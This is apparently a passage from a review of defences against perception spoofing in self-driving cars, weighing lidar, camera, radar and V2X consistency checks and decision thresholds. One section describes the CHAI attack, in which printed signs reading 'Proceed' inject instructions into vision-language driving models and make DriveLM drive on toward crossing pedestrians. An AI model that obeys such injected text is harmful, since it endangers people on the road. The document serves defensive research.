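| Check | False alarms, dense test | False alarms, sparse test | Dense fake pedestrians caught | Dense fake cyclists caught | Dense fake cars caught | Sparse fake cars caught |
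|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADoPT | 4.5 | 9.3 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 85.4 |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6 | 16.3 | 47.5 | 45.8 | 98.3 | 84.2 |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7 | 16.6 | 56.9 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 53.5 |
| CARLO | 47.2 | 47.9 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 54.4 |

Cho and colleagues supply the missing false-alarm rate for 3D-TC2, which wrongly flagged about one in five genuine frames on its own test recordings. They also found that CARLO did little better than chance, although its developers had reported that it cut the success rate of fake-car attacks to 5.5%. Their results call for some caution because they were promoting their own check, but two of them had also helped to develop CARLO, and the gap is large.

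ADoPT's false-alarm rate of 4.5% is still high, and at ten frames a second it would mean an average of 27 false alarms a minute. Cho and colleagues also used different clustering settings for the two attacks, each chosen for the best balance of detections and false alarms, but on the road no one would know in advance which attack a car will meet. Their software took 2.1 seconds per frame, long enough for a car at 30 metres per second to travel 63 metres. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

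Cho and colleagues name occlusion as one cause of false alarms. Using more earlier frames doesn't help if the vehicle was out of sight in all of them, and the results hardly changed between 2 and 15 frames. They also found that ADoPT tends to miss a fake that touches a real object, because the two merge into one cluster. They consider this fairly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. That seems right for a fake against the far side of a parked car, but less so for one that extends the parked car into the lane.

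Like the earlier test, this one used only single-frame attacks. Cho and colleagues suggest that ADoPT could stop longer attacks by deleting the false points as soon as it detects them, so that the false object never builds up a history across frames. But if a false alarm made the software delete a real van as it came out from behind a lorry, the software would find no history for the van in the next frame and could keep deleting it as it approached.

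Without the deletions, a lasting phantom and an emerging van can produce the same record of an alarm followed by acceptance. Where the object first appeared might distinguish them. A real vehicle comes into view at the edge of whatever was hiding it, while a careless attacker may place a phantom on open road. Neither 3D-TC2 nor ADoPT makes this comparison, and a careful attacker could defeat it by making the phantom first appear beside a parked lorry.

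### Does the object cast a shadow?

A single frame can also expose a phantom, because a solid object blocks laser light. Behind a real pedestrian is a region from which the lidar gets no returns, much like a shadow behind someone standing in front of a lamp. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, use geometry to work out where this gap should be. Its length along the ground is

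$$l = d\,\frac{h}{H-h}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the lidar to the far side of the object, $h$ is the height of the object and $H$ is the height of the lidar. With a lidar 1.8 metres above the road, a child 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 8 metres casts a 16-metre shadow.

A false object leaves only a partial shadow, or gap in the lidar points behind it. A lidar normally records only the strongest return from each laser pulse, so each false point replaces the true point behind it. But an attacker who can inject only 200 points can't remove all the returns from the road close to the car. In the KITTI recordings, made with a 64-beam lidar, an empty 2-by-2-metre patch of road 5 to 10 metres away returned an average of 859 points.

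Hau and colleagues first confirmed that real objects have shadows. They marked shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found one for 597 of 607 objects. The ten objects without one included 5 of the 444 cars and 4 of the 45 pedestrians, so a pedestrian was about eight times as likely as a car to lack a shadow.

The check then works as follows:

1. It draws lines from the lidar past the edges of the object's box to mark out the expected shadow.
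2. It collects any returns from that region up to 0.2 metres above the ground, which leaves out most branches and signs.
3. It gives each return a weight, which is largest just behind the object and along the centre line of the shadow, where stray returns are least likely.
4. It averages the weights, rescales the average to run from 0 to 1, and flags the object if the result exceeds 0.2.

Hau and colleagues placed fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead in 600 scenes, 200 for each type. They trimmed each fake to 200 points and removed the returns behind it, as a real attack would. The check caught 94% of the fakes and flagged 6.9% of real objects. They appear to have chosen the 0.2-metre height and the threshold from results on the same scenes, which tends to make the figures better than they would be on new scenes.

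The false alarms arose when a larger object stood behind a smaller one, such as a van behind a pedestrian, and returns from the larger object fell inside the smaller one's shadow. Hau and colleagues argue that such errors are rare and matter less because the car will still treat the object behind as real. But a car that treats the pedestrian as false and plans to stop just short of the van may hit the pedestrian.

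The check also works only at short range, because lidar returns become sparser with distance. Hau and colleagues calculate that beyond 10 metres, an attacker with 200 points could clear a complete shadow. They consider 10 metres enough because the attacks they aim to stop place an obstacle right in front of the car. A car covers that distance in one second at a town speed of 10 metres per second, and in a third of a second on a motorway. The van in the running example is 20 metres ahead, so it is out of range.

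Using shadows as evidence gives an attacker the new option of making a real object look fake. Because the score is an average, one false point in the middle of an otherwise empty shadow can set off the alarm. Hau and colleagues anticipated this and added a second stage that examines how the points in a suspicious shadow cluster. The shadows of phantoms usually contain several dense clusters of road returns, while 86% of genuine shadows contain none. An attacker would need at least 200 points to make an empty genuine shadow resemble a phantom's.

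That is what the best-equipped attacker could inject in 2020, so the protection depends on how spoofing equipment has developed since. Attackers need to inject more points to fool better lidars. Hau and colleagues concede that no defence would be viable if attackers matched the lidar's point density.

### Does a "person" move like a person?

Some attacks leave a real object in place and change only how the software classifies it. A screen on the back of a car can display a pattern that makes the following car's camera software classify the car ahead as a person, and the following car may then stop on a motorway. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which checks for such attacks by comparing the object's class with its movement.

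PercepGuard feeds the tracker's record of an object's bounding boxes to a small neural network trained to predict the object's class from the boxes alone. A person's box is usually tall, thin and near the edge of the image, while a car's is wider and often near the centre. If the network's prediction differs from the object detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

On BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, the check flagged at most 5% of genuine objects and caught up to 99% of attacks by people who did not know about it. Man and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the check. This attacker had to make a car's box tall and thin, as well as change its class, to pass it off as a person, and detection fell to 85.6%.

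To counter informed attacks, PercepGuard also checks the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to it. A pedestrian can't keep pace with a car at motorway speed, whatever the shape of the bounding box. In simulation, this brought detection of the informed attacks back up to 99%. In road trials with a screen or a projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, including some designed to evade it.

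Other researchers got worse results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 attacked sequences in which cars registered as pedestrians, and its F1 score was 0.781. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are true. For comparison, catching 99% of attacked sequences and raising false alarms on 5% of genuine ones would score about 0.97 if the two were equally common. The paper was promoting its own defence, which scored only slightly higher, at 0.812 to 0.834.

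A later attack cast far more doubt on the original result. *FlyTrap* (2025) targets single-object tracking cameras rather than self-driving cars. It reports running the published PercepGuard network on the last ten boxes of each attacked track, and the network flagged an average of 2.8% of these tracks. Man and colleagues had reported false alarms on about 5% of genuine objects. Taken at face value, these rates would make an alarm slight evidence that the object was genuine. The *FlyTrap* test used only the boxes, so it does not show how the version with speed information would have done.

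*VOGUES* describes a more demanding check of the same kind, which examines whether an object's parts, such as a person's limbs, move together as they should over time. It caught 96.78% of attacks on average, with 3.29% false alarms. Attackers who knew about the check had to disturb the image 30 times as strongly as in earlier attacks on trackers.

Real road users can also move in ways that don't match their class. Someone on an electric scooter looks like a pedestrian but may keep pace with city traffic, and a worker standing on the back step of a refuse lorry moves exactly as the lorry does. Adding speed to the check could make it more likely to mistake both for attacks, since a disguised car is also detected by its speed.

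PercepGuard is also of little use against a false cut-in. In the running example, the software correctly classes the van as a van, and the van appears to drift as vans do.

### The same principle at sea

An attacker who fools a camera may corrupt an object's apparent motion as well as its class, because both come from the same images. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) avoids this by taking the class from a camera and the motion from radar. It aims to detect an uncrewed attack boat disguised as ordinary traffic near a port. The boat really moves, so the attacker has to choose a course and speed that suit the disguise, which makes the case more like a hostile manoeuvre than a phantom object.

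The check has two limits for each class of vessel, one on speed and one on how fast the vessel closes in on the protected site. Reifschneider set them so that about 5% of ordinary approaches would exceed them. For pleasure craft, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. No public recordings of real attacks exist, so the test replaced the end of each ordinary boat's track with a simulated attack. The tracks came from a week of US ship-position reports, used in place of radar.

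The table covers attacks disguised as pleasure craft that began within 4 nautical miles of the site. Each row is based on about 105 simulated runs, many of which reused the same original tracks.

| Simulated attack | Flagged on speed | Flagged on closing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at the site, 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| Straight at the site, 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Straight at the site, 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
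| 60 degrees off the direct line, 20 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 70 degrees off the direct line, 30 knots | 99% | 27% |

Many of the lower figures reflect false alarms. In the 10-knot runs, for example, the boat stayed below both limits, and the flags came from the recorded part of the track, before the simulated attack began. Together, the two limits flagged 4.9% of ordinary approaches, but 12.3% of those by pleasure craft, which are both the class with the most false alarms and the best disguise for a fast attacker.

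Knowing the type of vessel helped less than the principle might suggest. When Reifschneider applied one closing-rate limit to every type, detection of the straight 20-knot runs fell only from 95% to 90%. Most of the benefit came from measuring the boat's movement relative to what was being protected, however the camera classified it.

An attacker who knows the limits can stay below both by approaching slowly or in a spiral, but this takes at least 31 minutes from 6 nautical miles out. If the boat spirals in at 20 knots and turns towards the site for the last mile, the closing-rate limit catches 93% of runs, but typically gives only half a minute of warning.

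A port can use the delay to send out a patrol. A self-driving car gains much less from forcing an attacker to be gentle, because a gentle cut-in still takes only a few seconds and may still make the car brake. An attack also stands out less on a motorway, where vehicles constantly close in on each other, than in a port, where a pleasure boat heading fast and straight for a berth is unusual.

### Sudden changes in the camera images

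End-to-end driving systems may not produce boxes or tracks that a check could examine. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests the camera images instead. Its detector receives images from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two moments a twentieth of a second apart. One part of the network compares the three views with each other, and another compares the earlier moment with the later one. The detector then labels the images as normal or as one of three attacks.

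Sahu and colleagues simulated three attacks: blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser; coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference; and small changes to the image that make object detectors report things that are not there. They can be very damaging. Continuous blur cut the driving score of one system, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.13, and blur that struck only about twice a second cut it to 36. Single runs varied a lot, though, and another system, Interfuser, scored 74 without any attack and 100 under some of the electromagnetic ones.

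The detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. Sahu and colleagues trained it on one simulated route and tested it on another, so it can't have succeeded just by memorising the scenery. However, the training and the test used the same three types of attack. When they looked only for unusual images, without training on the attacks, the blurred images stood out somewhat, but the other two types overlapped heavily with normal images. A new kind of attack could therefore go unnoticed.

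The normal images are the weaker half of the test. All 1,780 came from one simulated route 1,130 metres long. Sahu and colleagues do not report the weather or lighting on the routes and describe no test with glare, rain or rare traffic scenes. These conditions matter most for this kind of check. Low sun may dazzle one camera but not its neighbour, spray from a lorry can blur the view within a fraction of a second, and leaving a tunnel changes every image at once. Even if all 1,780 samples were independent, the result would be compatible with about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 checks a second.

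The attackers in the test also did not know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an attacker would need very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals to evade it, and that background noise would make this precision hard to achieve. This is plausible for the two attacks that use those signals, but the third changes the digital image directly, so noise on the road would not interfere with it.

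### What the attacker has to add

The checks differ in how much extra work they force on an attacker who knows about them. The entries in the last two columns include cases the papers did not test.

| Check | What a genuine object should have | How an attacker could imitate it | A genuine event that could fail the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 and ADoPT | A past | Keep the phantom in place for several frames | A vehicle comes out from behind a lorry |
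| Shadow-Catcher | A gap in the laser returns behind it | Inject more points, or put the phantom more than 10 metres away | A pedestrian stands in front of a van |
| PercepGuard | Movement that suits its class | Control the shape and movement of the box as well as the class | A scooter rider keeps pace with cars |
| Reifschneider's limits | A normal speed and approach for its class | Approach slowly or indirectly | A fast pleasure boat heads for its berth |
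| AD² | Agreement between cameras and between moments | Change the scene itself, or alter the images gradually | Glare or spray affects one camera |

A false object's past is the easiest feature to fake, because the attacker already needs the phantom to last long enough for the tracker to accept it. Making it last that long also removes the evidence that 3D-TC2 and ADoPT rely on. A convincing shadow takes many more false points and doesn't make the car brake harder, so at close range an attacker would have to add it solely to pass the shadow test. PercepGuard with speed information has a similar advantage against a car disguised as a person, since the attacker would have to falsify the speed measurements too.

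The painted van passes nearly all of these checks without extra work. It is a solid vehicle that has been in view for some time, it blocks laser light, and the software classifies it correctly. Its paint never changes, and all the cameras record the same pattern. Only its perceived position is false, and that position is off by about half a metre and changes smoothly. To detect this error, the car must measure the van's position in a way that does not depend on how the paint looks.

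## Can a second source of information settle the doubt?

A lidar might expose the painted van's false drift, because the pattern was designed to mislead software that works from camera images. More generally, a second source of information helps if it observes the same event as the first and the attacker doesn't control both.

Bayes' theorem shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera reports a cut-in, and a second sensor contradicts it in 90% of attacks but only 2% of genuine cut-ins. A contradiction then multiplies the odds of an attack by 45, and agreement divides them by about 10. If the attacker can also fool the second sensor in half of the attacks it would otherwise contradict, a contradiction still multiplies the odds by about 22, but agreement divides them by only about 1.8. Agreement is therefore strong evidence against an attack only if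 fooling both sensors is difficult.

When attacks are rare, an attack remains unlikely even if a second source contradicts the first. If one encounter in a million is an attack, a contradiction raises the chance of an attack only to about one in 22,000.

### Comparing camera, radar and lidar

Before comparing two sensors, the software converts their measurements to the same coordinates and the same moment, and works out which detections belong to the same object. It can then test the difference between the two positions:

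$$d^2 = \frac{(y_{\text{cam}} - y_{\text{lidar}})^2}{\sigma_{\text{cam}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{lidar}}^2}$$

Here $y_{\text{cam}}$ and $y_{\text{lidar}}$ are the van's sideways position as measured by the camera and the lidar, and the two $\sigma$ are the expected errors in those measurements. The formula assumes that the errors are independent.

This is the residual test again, with a second sensor in place of the motion model. When a van really cuts in, both sensors record the movement, so the difference between them stays small however abruptly the driver steers. A false drift that affects only the camera produces a growing difference, even if it follows the path of a normal lane change.

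The test flags the painted van, whose box was 0.52 metres out by the third frame, only if the combined error of the two sensors is below about 0.2 metres. *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (van der Ploeg, Smit and colleagues, 2021) simulates sensors whose position measurements all have noise of 3 centimetres or less. With sensors that good, the displacement would score nearly 290, well above the alarm threshold of 6.63. But if the camera's expected error were 0.3 metres, the van would go undetected, as it did with the motion model.

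Sensors also disagree when there is no attack. Van der Ploeg and colleagues list poor calibration, the sensor's own limits and environmental conditions as causes of abnormal readings. Sensors differ in range, so one may detect a distant vehicle before the others. They also sit in different places on the car, so a lidar on the roof may have a clear view of a van that a lorry hides from a radar in the bumper. Fog scatters light, so it affects cameras and lidar more than radar.

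Timing can also make the sensors disagree. If the gap to a van is closing at 5 metres per second and the camera's measurement is a tenth of a second older than the lidar's, the two positions will differ by half a metre along the road, about as much as the painted van's false displacement.

With a third sensor, the car could go with the majority, but the majority can be wrong. The radar might show a lorry ahead while the camera and lidar show an empty road. An attacker may have spoofed the radar, but in thick fog the camera and lidar may both have missed a real lorry. The software therefore has to consider what each sensor can detect in the current conditions, as well as how many sensors agree.

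Some attacks also affect several sensors at once. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 attack, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, and classes it as one that physically changes the surroundings so that the car fails to detect an object. The attack targeted perception software that combines sensors, so having two sensors did not protect the car. Fooling two sensors by sending each its own false signals is harder, because the false positions have to agree to within the tolerance of the comparison. Comparing sensors also does not reveal whether a driver is cutting in deliberately.

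### Two programs, one image

A car can get a second source of information without another sensor by running two programs on the same camera image. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compare the output of an object detector with that of an instance segmentation program, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. An attack designed for one program may affect the other differently.

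Their check pairs a detection from one program with a detection from the other if both have the same class and overlap enough. The overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, and the paper gives 50% as an example of a minimum. The consistency score for the whole image works out as

$$C = \frac{2m}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs, and $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ are the numbers of objects that each program reports. The score is 1 if every object has a partner and 0 if none has. The software raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

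Chen and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 images from the BDD100K driving recordings. They altered each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, calculating the changes to ruin the output of one chosen program. They tested 30 pairs, each combining one of six object detectors with one of five segmentation programs. The area under the curve (AUC), on which random guessing scores 0.5, was above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best.

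Pairs of similar programs detected attacks most reliably. One attack cut its target's accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18, and cut the score of a closely related segmentation program, which it had not targeted, from 19.8 to 1.5. The two programs failed in different ways, so their outputs disagreed. A less similar program fell only from 21.0 to 9.4 under the same attack, but pairs like this detected attacks less reliably. A pair chosen to detect attacks may therefore leave the car without a correct reading to fall back on.

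The researchers also built an attack designed to make both programs wrong in the same way. For one pair, the average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 when the attack targeted only the object detector, and 0.52 when it targeted both programs. The AUC was still 0.95 for the attack on both. This is encouraging, although the researchers acknowledge that the attack's design could be improved.

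The paper does not give a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold or separate results for rare traffic scenes. Even if the check had raised no false alarms on the 1,000 clean images, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. The software can process 20 images a second, so that rate would produce 216 false alarms an hour.

A bigger weakness for cut-ins is that the score covers the whole image. Suppose both programs correctly find the same ten vehicles, and an attack makes the object detector report one extra van in the car's lane. The score is then 20/21, or 0.95, higher than the clean average of 0.91. The check would work much better on an empty road. In a small physical test, the researchers drove towards a stop sign with an adversarial pattern. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector missed the sign, but the segmentation program still found it, and the check recorded an attack.

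Checking each object separately would expose the extra van, but it would also flag many real vehicles. An average of 0.91 without an attack means that roughly 9% of detections have no match.

The painted van could probably pass a separate check as well. If it is 2 metres wide and its box is 0.52 metres too far to one side, the box and the true outline still overlap by about 59%. If a screen on the back of a car shows a convincing picture of a person, both programs may detect a person, because the false content is in the image they share.

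### Can a language model spot an impossible scene?

A stop sign that travels along a motorway at 100 km/h is hard to explain, even if every sensor detects it. Noticing this takes general knowledge about traffic, which large language models learn from their training text. But driving systems built on these models don't necessarily use this knowledge to look for attacks. Song and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ACERO, tested four such systems that receive a written description of the scene. Attacks on object detection succeeded against them 59% of the time on average, and attacks on tracking 72.5% of the time.

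Their alternative, HUDSON, works in five steps:

1. It collects the tracked objects, the car's own position and speed, the lane layout, the location and the weather from the driving software.
2. It turns several frames of these data into a written description.
3. It asks a language model to look for three kinds of contradiction. A temporal one might be a pedestrian who becomes a vehicle in the next frame, a spatial one a person moving at 70 km/h, and a contextual one a 100 km/h sign in a school zone.
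4. The model chooses from a short list of actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and takes any contradiction into account.
5. If its choice differs from that of the ordinary driving software, HUDSON examines its stated reasons.

The researchers ran 3,300 simulated attacks with GPT-4 as the language model, repeating 33 set-ups in different weather. Each test had four normal frames followed by three falsified ones. GPT-4 detected a contradiction in 83.3% of the tests and chose a safe action in 86.4%. It detected every attack that removed an object or changed its class, but results for the other attacks varied much more.

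| What the attack made the car perceive | Contradiction noticed | Safe action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle moves into the car's lane | 97.2% | 100% |
| The vehicle ahead moves out of the lane | 48% | 45% |
| A pedestrian moves into the car's path | 25.2% | 72.5% |
| A pedestrian moves out of the car's path | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| An extra vehicle | 96.7% | 100% |
| An extra pedestrian | 71.7% | 76.7% |
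| An extra stop sign | 90% | 13.3% |

The false cut-in in the first row is the case closest to the drifting van. The 97.2% result is impressive, but the attacks may have been easier to spot than a gentle drift. In the paper's worked example of a false move out of the lane, the vehicle's box jumps sideways from one frame to the next, and GPT-4 flags the lane change as too rapid. A description of the painted van would not include a jump like this.

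The second row is more worrying, because the car may drive into the vehicle ahead, and GPT-4 chose a safe action in fewer than half of these tests. The low figure for stop signs is less serious, because GPT-4 usually noticed that the sign was odd but stopped anyway, as many careful drivers would.

Most of this performance depends on the instructions. Without them, GPT-4 chose a safe action in only 14.5% of 330 tests and didn't call any of the attacked scenes inconsistent.

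In a further test of 100 scenes without an attack, GPT-4 always chose a safe action but wrongly called seven scenes inconsistent. In five of these it flagged the road as suspiciously empty, and in the other two a simulator bug had changed a vehicle's identification number. With only 100 scenes, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 14%. The paper does not report separate results for real cut-ins or for vehicles that emerge from behind a lorry. False alarms would be most likely in these cases, because HUDSON's instructions tell the model to be wary of rapidly changing positions, which real traffic also produces.

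In one test, an attack added a fake pedestrian to a rainy street, and GPT-4 wrongly judged the scene realistic because rain and the limited range of the description could explain the sudden appearance. The same explanation could easily have been right for a real pedestrian in the rain.

HUDSON also doesn't observe the road independently, because its input comes from the same perception software that the attacker has deceived. It adds only knowledge of how traffic normally behaves, so it needs some normal frames from before the attack and did worse when the researchers gave it fewer of them.

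Slow responses are another obstacle. GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to answer, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 354 metres in that time. Two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, took 2.4 and 3.2 seconds but detected fewer attacks (73.6% and 63.6% respectively).

### Models that look at the image themselves

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so they don't depend on another program's list of objects. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) propose running such a model alongside the ordinary perception software. They claim that these models resist attacks not seen in training.

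The researchers trained six of the models to recognise traffic signs, choose a steering direction and find vehicles, then tested them with shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflaged vehicles. According to the paper, conventional networks lost between 33% and 74% of their accuracy, while the vision-language models lost less than 8% on average.

The paper's own results table gives slightly larger losses, averaging 8.7 percentage points for models trained on one task each and 8.3 for models trained on all three. Losses were largest on traffic signs, at up to 15.8 points. One model, NVILA, lost less than 0.3 points on each of the other two tasks. These models still have a large advantage over conventional networks.

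It's less clear that the models are robust to attacks designed specifically to fool them. "Unseen" here means that the models had not trained on the attacks. The paper reports no attacks redesigned for these models, and attacks often work poorly on models they weren't designed for, as the painted van's pattern did. The test supports using a very different model as a second source, as long as the attacker has not prepared for it.

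Response times, at least, are becoming practical. On a server-grade graphics processor, one model took 851 milliseconds per image, but NVILA took only 80. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 2.4 metres in that time. MohajerAnsari and colleagues caution that the hardware in a car is much more limited.

### A sign that gives orders

An attacker also has a new way to influence the car if its model can read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed printed instructions where the cameras of drones and driving systems would see them. One target was DriveLM, a driving system that answers a chain of questions about a scene before choosing an action. In one example, pedestrians were crossing the road, and DriveLM correctly decided to stop even though a person was holding a sign that read "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, DriveLM decided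 to drive on.

Plain signs often failed, so the researchers used software to search for wording and appearance that worked across several images of a scene. The attacker needed to know the model's general instructions and be able to test signs on it, but did not need to know how it worked internally. The attack's success rate reached 81.8% against DriveLM and 95.5% against a drone's tracking system in simulation, and was at least 87% on a small real robotic vehicle. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

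These results don't contradict those for the vision-language models above, because the attacks exploit different weaknesses. A shadow or a camouflage pattern makes the software misread what is there. In *CHAI*, the model reads the sign correctly but gives it too much weight in deciding what to do. A second camera would not help, since it would show the same sign. Song and colleagues foresaw this kind of problem and gave HUDSON a description with a fixed format, so that an attacker could change the numbers in it but not add instructions.

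A self-driving car can't simply ignore hand-held signs, because road workers use them. But a real worker's sign may also look suspicious to a model that searches for contradictions. In one of HUDSON's tests, an attack made the car ahead register as a stop sign. GPT-4 reasoned that traffic signs do not move and correctly kept the car's speed unchanged. But a stop sign also moves when a worker carries it along a motorway, where stop signs are rare. The same reasoning could lead the car to drive through the roadworks without stopping.

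A better approach may be to treat the text as information about what somebody wants, and to decide separately whether to comply. Cones, a reflective jacket and a queue of stopped traffic all make it more likely that the person has authority. The consequences of complying also matter. Stopping for a doubtful sign usually only delays the car, although a sudden stop on a motorway is dangerous. If the sign directs the car to proceed, the rest of the driving software can still prevent it from driving towards anyone in its path, whatever the language model outputs. This would have prevented the failure in the DriveLM example.

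Under this rule, anyone with a convincing sign could still stop the car, as they could stop a human driver. Road workers also sometimes direct traffic across a solid line or into the opposite lane, and a car that accepts only cautious instructions would get stuck there. Accepting all instructions would avoid this problem but leave the car open to attack.

### A warning by radio

V2X messages can provide information that the car's own sensors cannot. If a lorry hides a van that is about to cut in, the van can send a warning several seconds before the manoeuvre is visible. But the car may have no way to check the message during those seconds, and an attacker could send the same message when there is no van.

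van der Ploeg and colleagues studied this problem at a simulated junction, where a roadside camera tells an approaching car about pedestrians and cyclists. A hacked roadside unit could report that someone waiting at the kerb is in the road, which might cause a needless stop. It could also place someone who is crossing safely at the kerb, which might cause a collision.

The car's software predicts where the pedestrian will be next and compares this with what its radar, lidar and camera measure and what the roadside unit reports. For each source, it squares the differences and averages them over recent readings. If the average exceeds that source's threshold, the software ignores the source until its readings return to normal. In one example, the hacked unit's reports were off by 1.28 metres, and the error showed up clearly in the differences between its reports and the predictions. The paper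 concludes that the method can detect and counter such errors robustly.

Comparing the residuals can also help with unusual behaviour. If a real pedestrian suddenly starts to run, the prediction will disagree with all four sources at once, which suggests that the person has changed speed and the sources are fine. But the software has to compare the residuals across sources to detect this. If it only tests each source against its own threshold, it could reject four correct readings.

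The attack began only once the pedestrian was visible to every sensor on the car. That is a fair test of the comparison, but the car needs the roadside unit most when its own view is blocked. The unit may then be the only source, leaving nothing to compare it with.

### The honest sender of an unlikely message

If a sender is out of sight, the car can still check whether the sender's messages are physically possible. These plausibility checks use simple rules: the reported position has to be within radio range, its changes have to match the reported speed, and two vehicles can't occupy the same space. The rules catch careless attackers but miss false messages with realistic numbers.

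Stricter rules can reject true messages. Suppose a hidden car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared to avoid an accident. After one second it has covered 26 metres, but a check based on steady speed predicts 30. If the expected error is 1 metre, the scaled square of the 4-metre difference is 16, and the check flags the message as false. V2X is most useful for warnings like this one. A rule that rejects only physically impossible braking would accept the warning, but it would also accept any false one with the same numbers.

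The behaviour of other vehicles can sometimes settle the doubt. If the lorry between the two cars also brakes, the warning is more likely to be true. Several messages that agree are weaker evidence than they seem, because one attacker may send them all, or several senders may collude.

The same problem affects misbehaviour detection, in which vehicles identify senders of false messages and may report them so that others stop trusting them. If ten cars use the same rule, one real emergency stop can produce ten accusations, all based on the same mistake. An attacker could also falsely accuse an honest sender to get it excluded, and nearby cars would then ignore its real warnings. A system that acts on accusations needs to check the accusers as carefully as the accused, and should probably require evidence from more than one event.

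### Is 11 seconds fast enough?

V2X messages also allow vehicles to travel close together in a line, or platoon, because each receives the planned acceleration of the one ahead. Ghosh, Saha and Roy (2024), in *A Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Scheme For CAV Under Changing Driving Environment*, designed a detector for a platoon that switches between motorway and city settings. Each vehicle stays half a second behind the one ahead on the motorway and 1.2 seconds behind it in the city. An attacker may falsify the messages between vehicles or the roadside command that selects the setting.

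For each vehicle, the detector predicts the gap to the vehicle ahead and compares it with the measured gap. An error by one vehicle also affects those behind it, so the detector subtracts the error of the vehicle in front before it decides whom to flag:

$$r_c = \max\left(0,\; r_i^2 - \lVert e_{i-1} \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the residual for the gap of vehicle $i$, and $e_{i-1}$ is the detector's estimation error for the vehicle in front. If $r_c$ exceeds a threshold, a second program checks whether the roadside command was false. It runs the same calculation with the messages the vehicle received from the one ahead, whether or not they were true. If the predicted gap is still wrong, those messages can't fully explain the error, and the command is the likely cause.

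The design depends on the attacker not controlling both sources. Ghosh and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the satellite or visual positioning data at the same time as the messages. They also assume that messages arrive without delay.

They simulated a platoon of 12 vehicles, with the leader following recorded motorway or city driving. In three detailed examples, the detector raised an alarm within 2 to 5 seconds, and the second program identified a false roadside command within another 2 seconds. Over 720 runs with attacks of varying strength, the detector caught 93% of attacks, on average within 11 seconds. Most of the attacks it missed were weak.

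An average of 11 seconds is far too slow for a cut-in like the one in the motorway example, where the van would be in front of the car within 2 seconds. Even the fastest of the three detailed examples would leave almost no time to respond. The 11-second average may also be too slow for a strong attack on the platoon itself. At 30 metres per second, vehicles spaced half a second apart have a gap of 15 metres. If a false message made one vehicle accelerate at 1 metre per second squared relative to the one ahead, it would close that gap in about 5.5 seconds.

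The delay matters less for slow attacks. In the earlier cruise-control example, the car would have lost only 2.2 metres of its 45-metre gap after 11 seconds, so an alarm then would still be useful. But the detector is also more likely to miss an attack this weak.

The simulations did not include a real cut-in, which would make the gap jump as it does in ordinary cruise control. The threshold for $r_c$ was 0.25, so an unexplained error of just over half a metre in the gap triggers an alarm. If a van moves into a 15-metre gap and leaves 5 metres in front of the following vehicle, the squared residual jumps to about 100. The detector would flag the following vehicle as under attack, although its messages and measurements were correct.

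Ghosh and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with data from test drives on city, suburban and motorway routes at different times of day. Including enough cut-ins in that data to prevent these false alarms would raise the threshold, which would also let more attacks through.

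## What should the car do while it is unsure?

In the motorway example, the car has about 4 seconds before it would hit the van, and the evidence that could show whether the van is really drifting may take longer than that to arrive. Holding its speed while it waits is also a response, so the car needs to choose one that works reasonably well whether or not the van is moving over.

### When is braking worth it?

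Let $p$ be the probability that the object ahead is real, $B$ the cost of braking for nothing and $C$ the cost of a collision. If the car brakes, it wastes the braking with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)B$. If it carries on, it hits the object with probability $p$, so the expected cost is $pC$. Braking is the better choice when $pC$ is larger than $(1-p)B$, which means when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+C}$$

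If braking for a phantom does 1 unit of harm and failing to brake for a real object does 99, the car should brake whenever the object is more than 1% likely to be real. It should therefore brake even if the object is 98% likely to be a phantom.

This version of the rule assumes that braking always prevents the collision. If it would prevent only half of them, the threshold rises to about 2%. A tailgating lorry can have a larger effect. If it raises the harm of needless braking from 1 to 10, the threshold becomes 9%.

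An attack detector can rarely lower the probability that far. With the attack rate and detector from the earlier illustration, the object would still have a 1.1% chance of being real after four independent alarms, so the car should still brake. The rule depends only on whether the reading is true, so innocent errors such as reflections also count towards the chance that nothing is there, and they are probably far more common than attacks.

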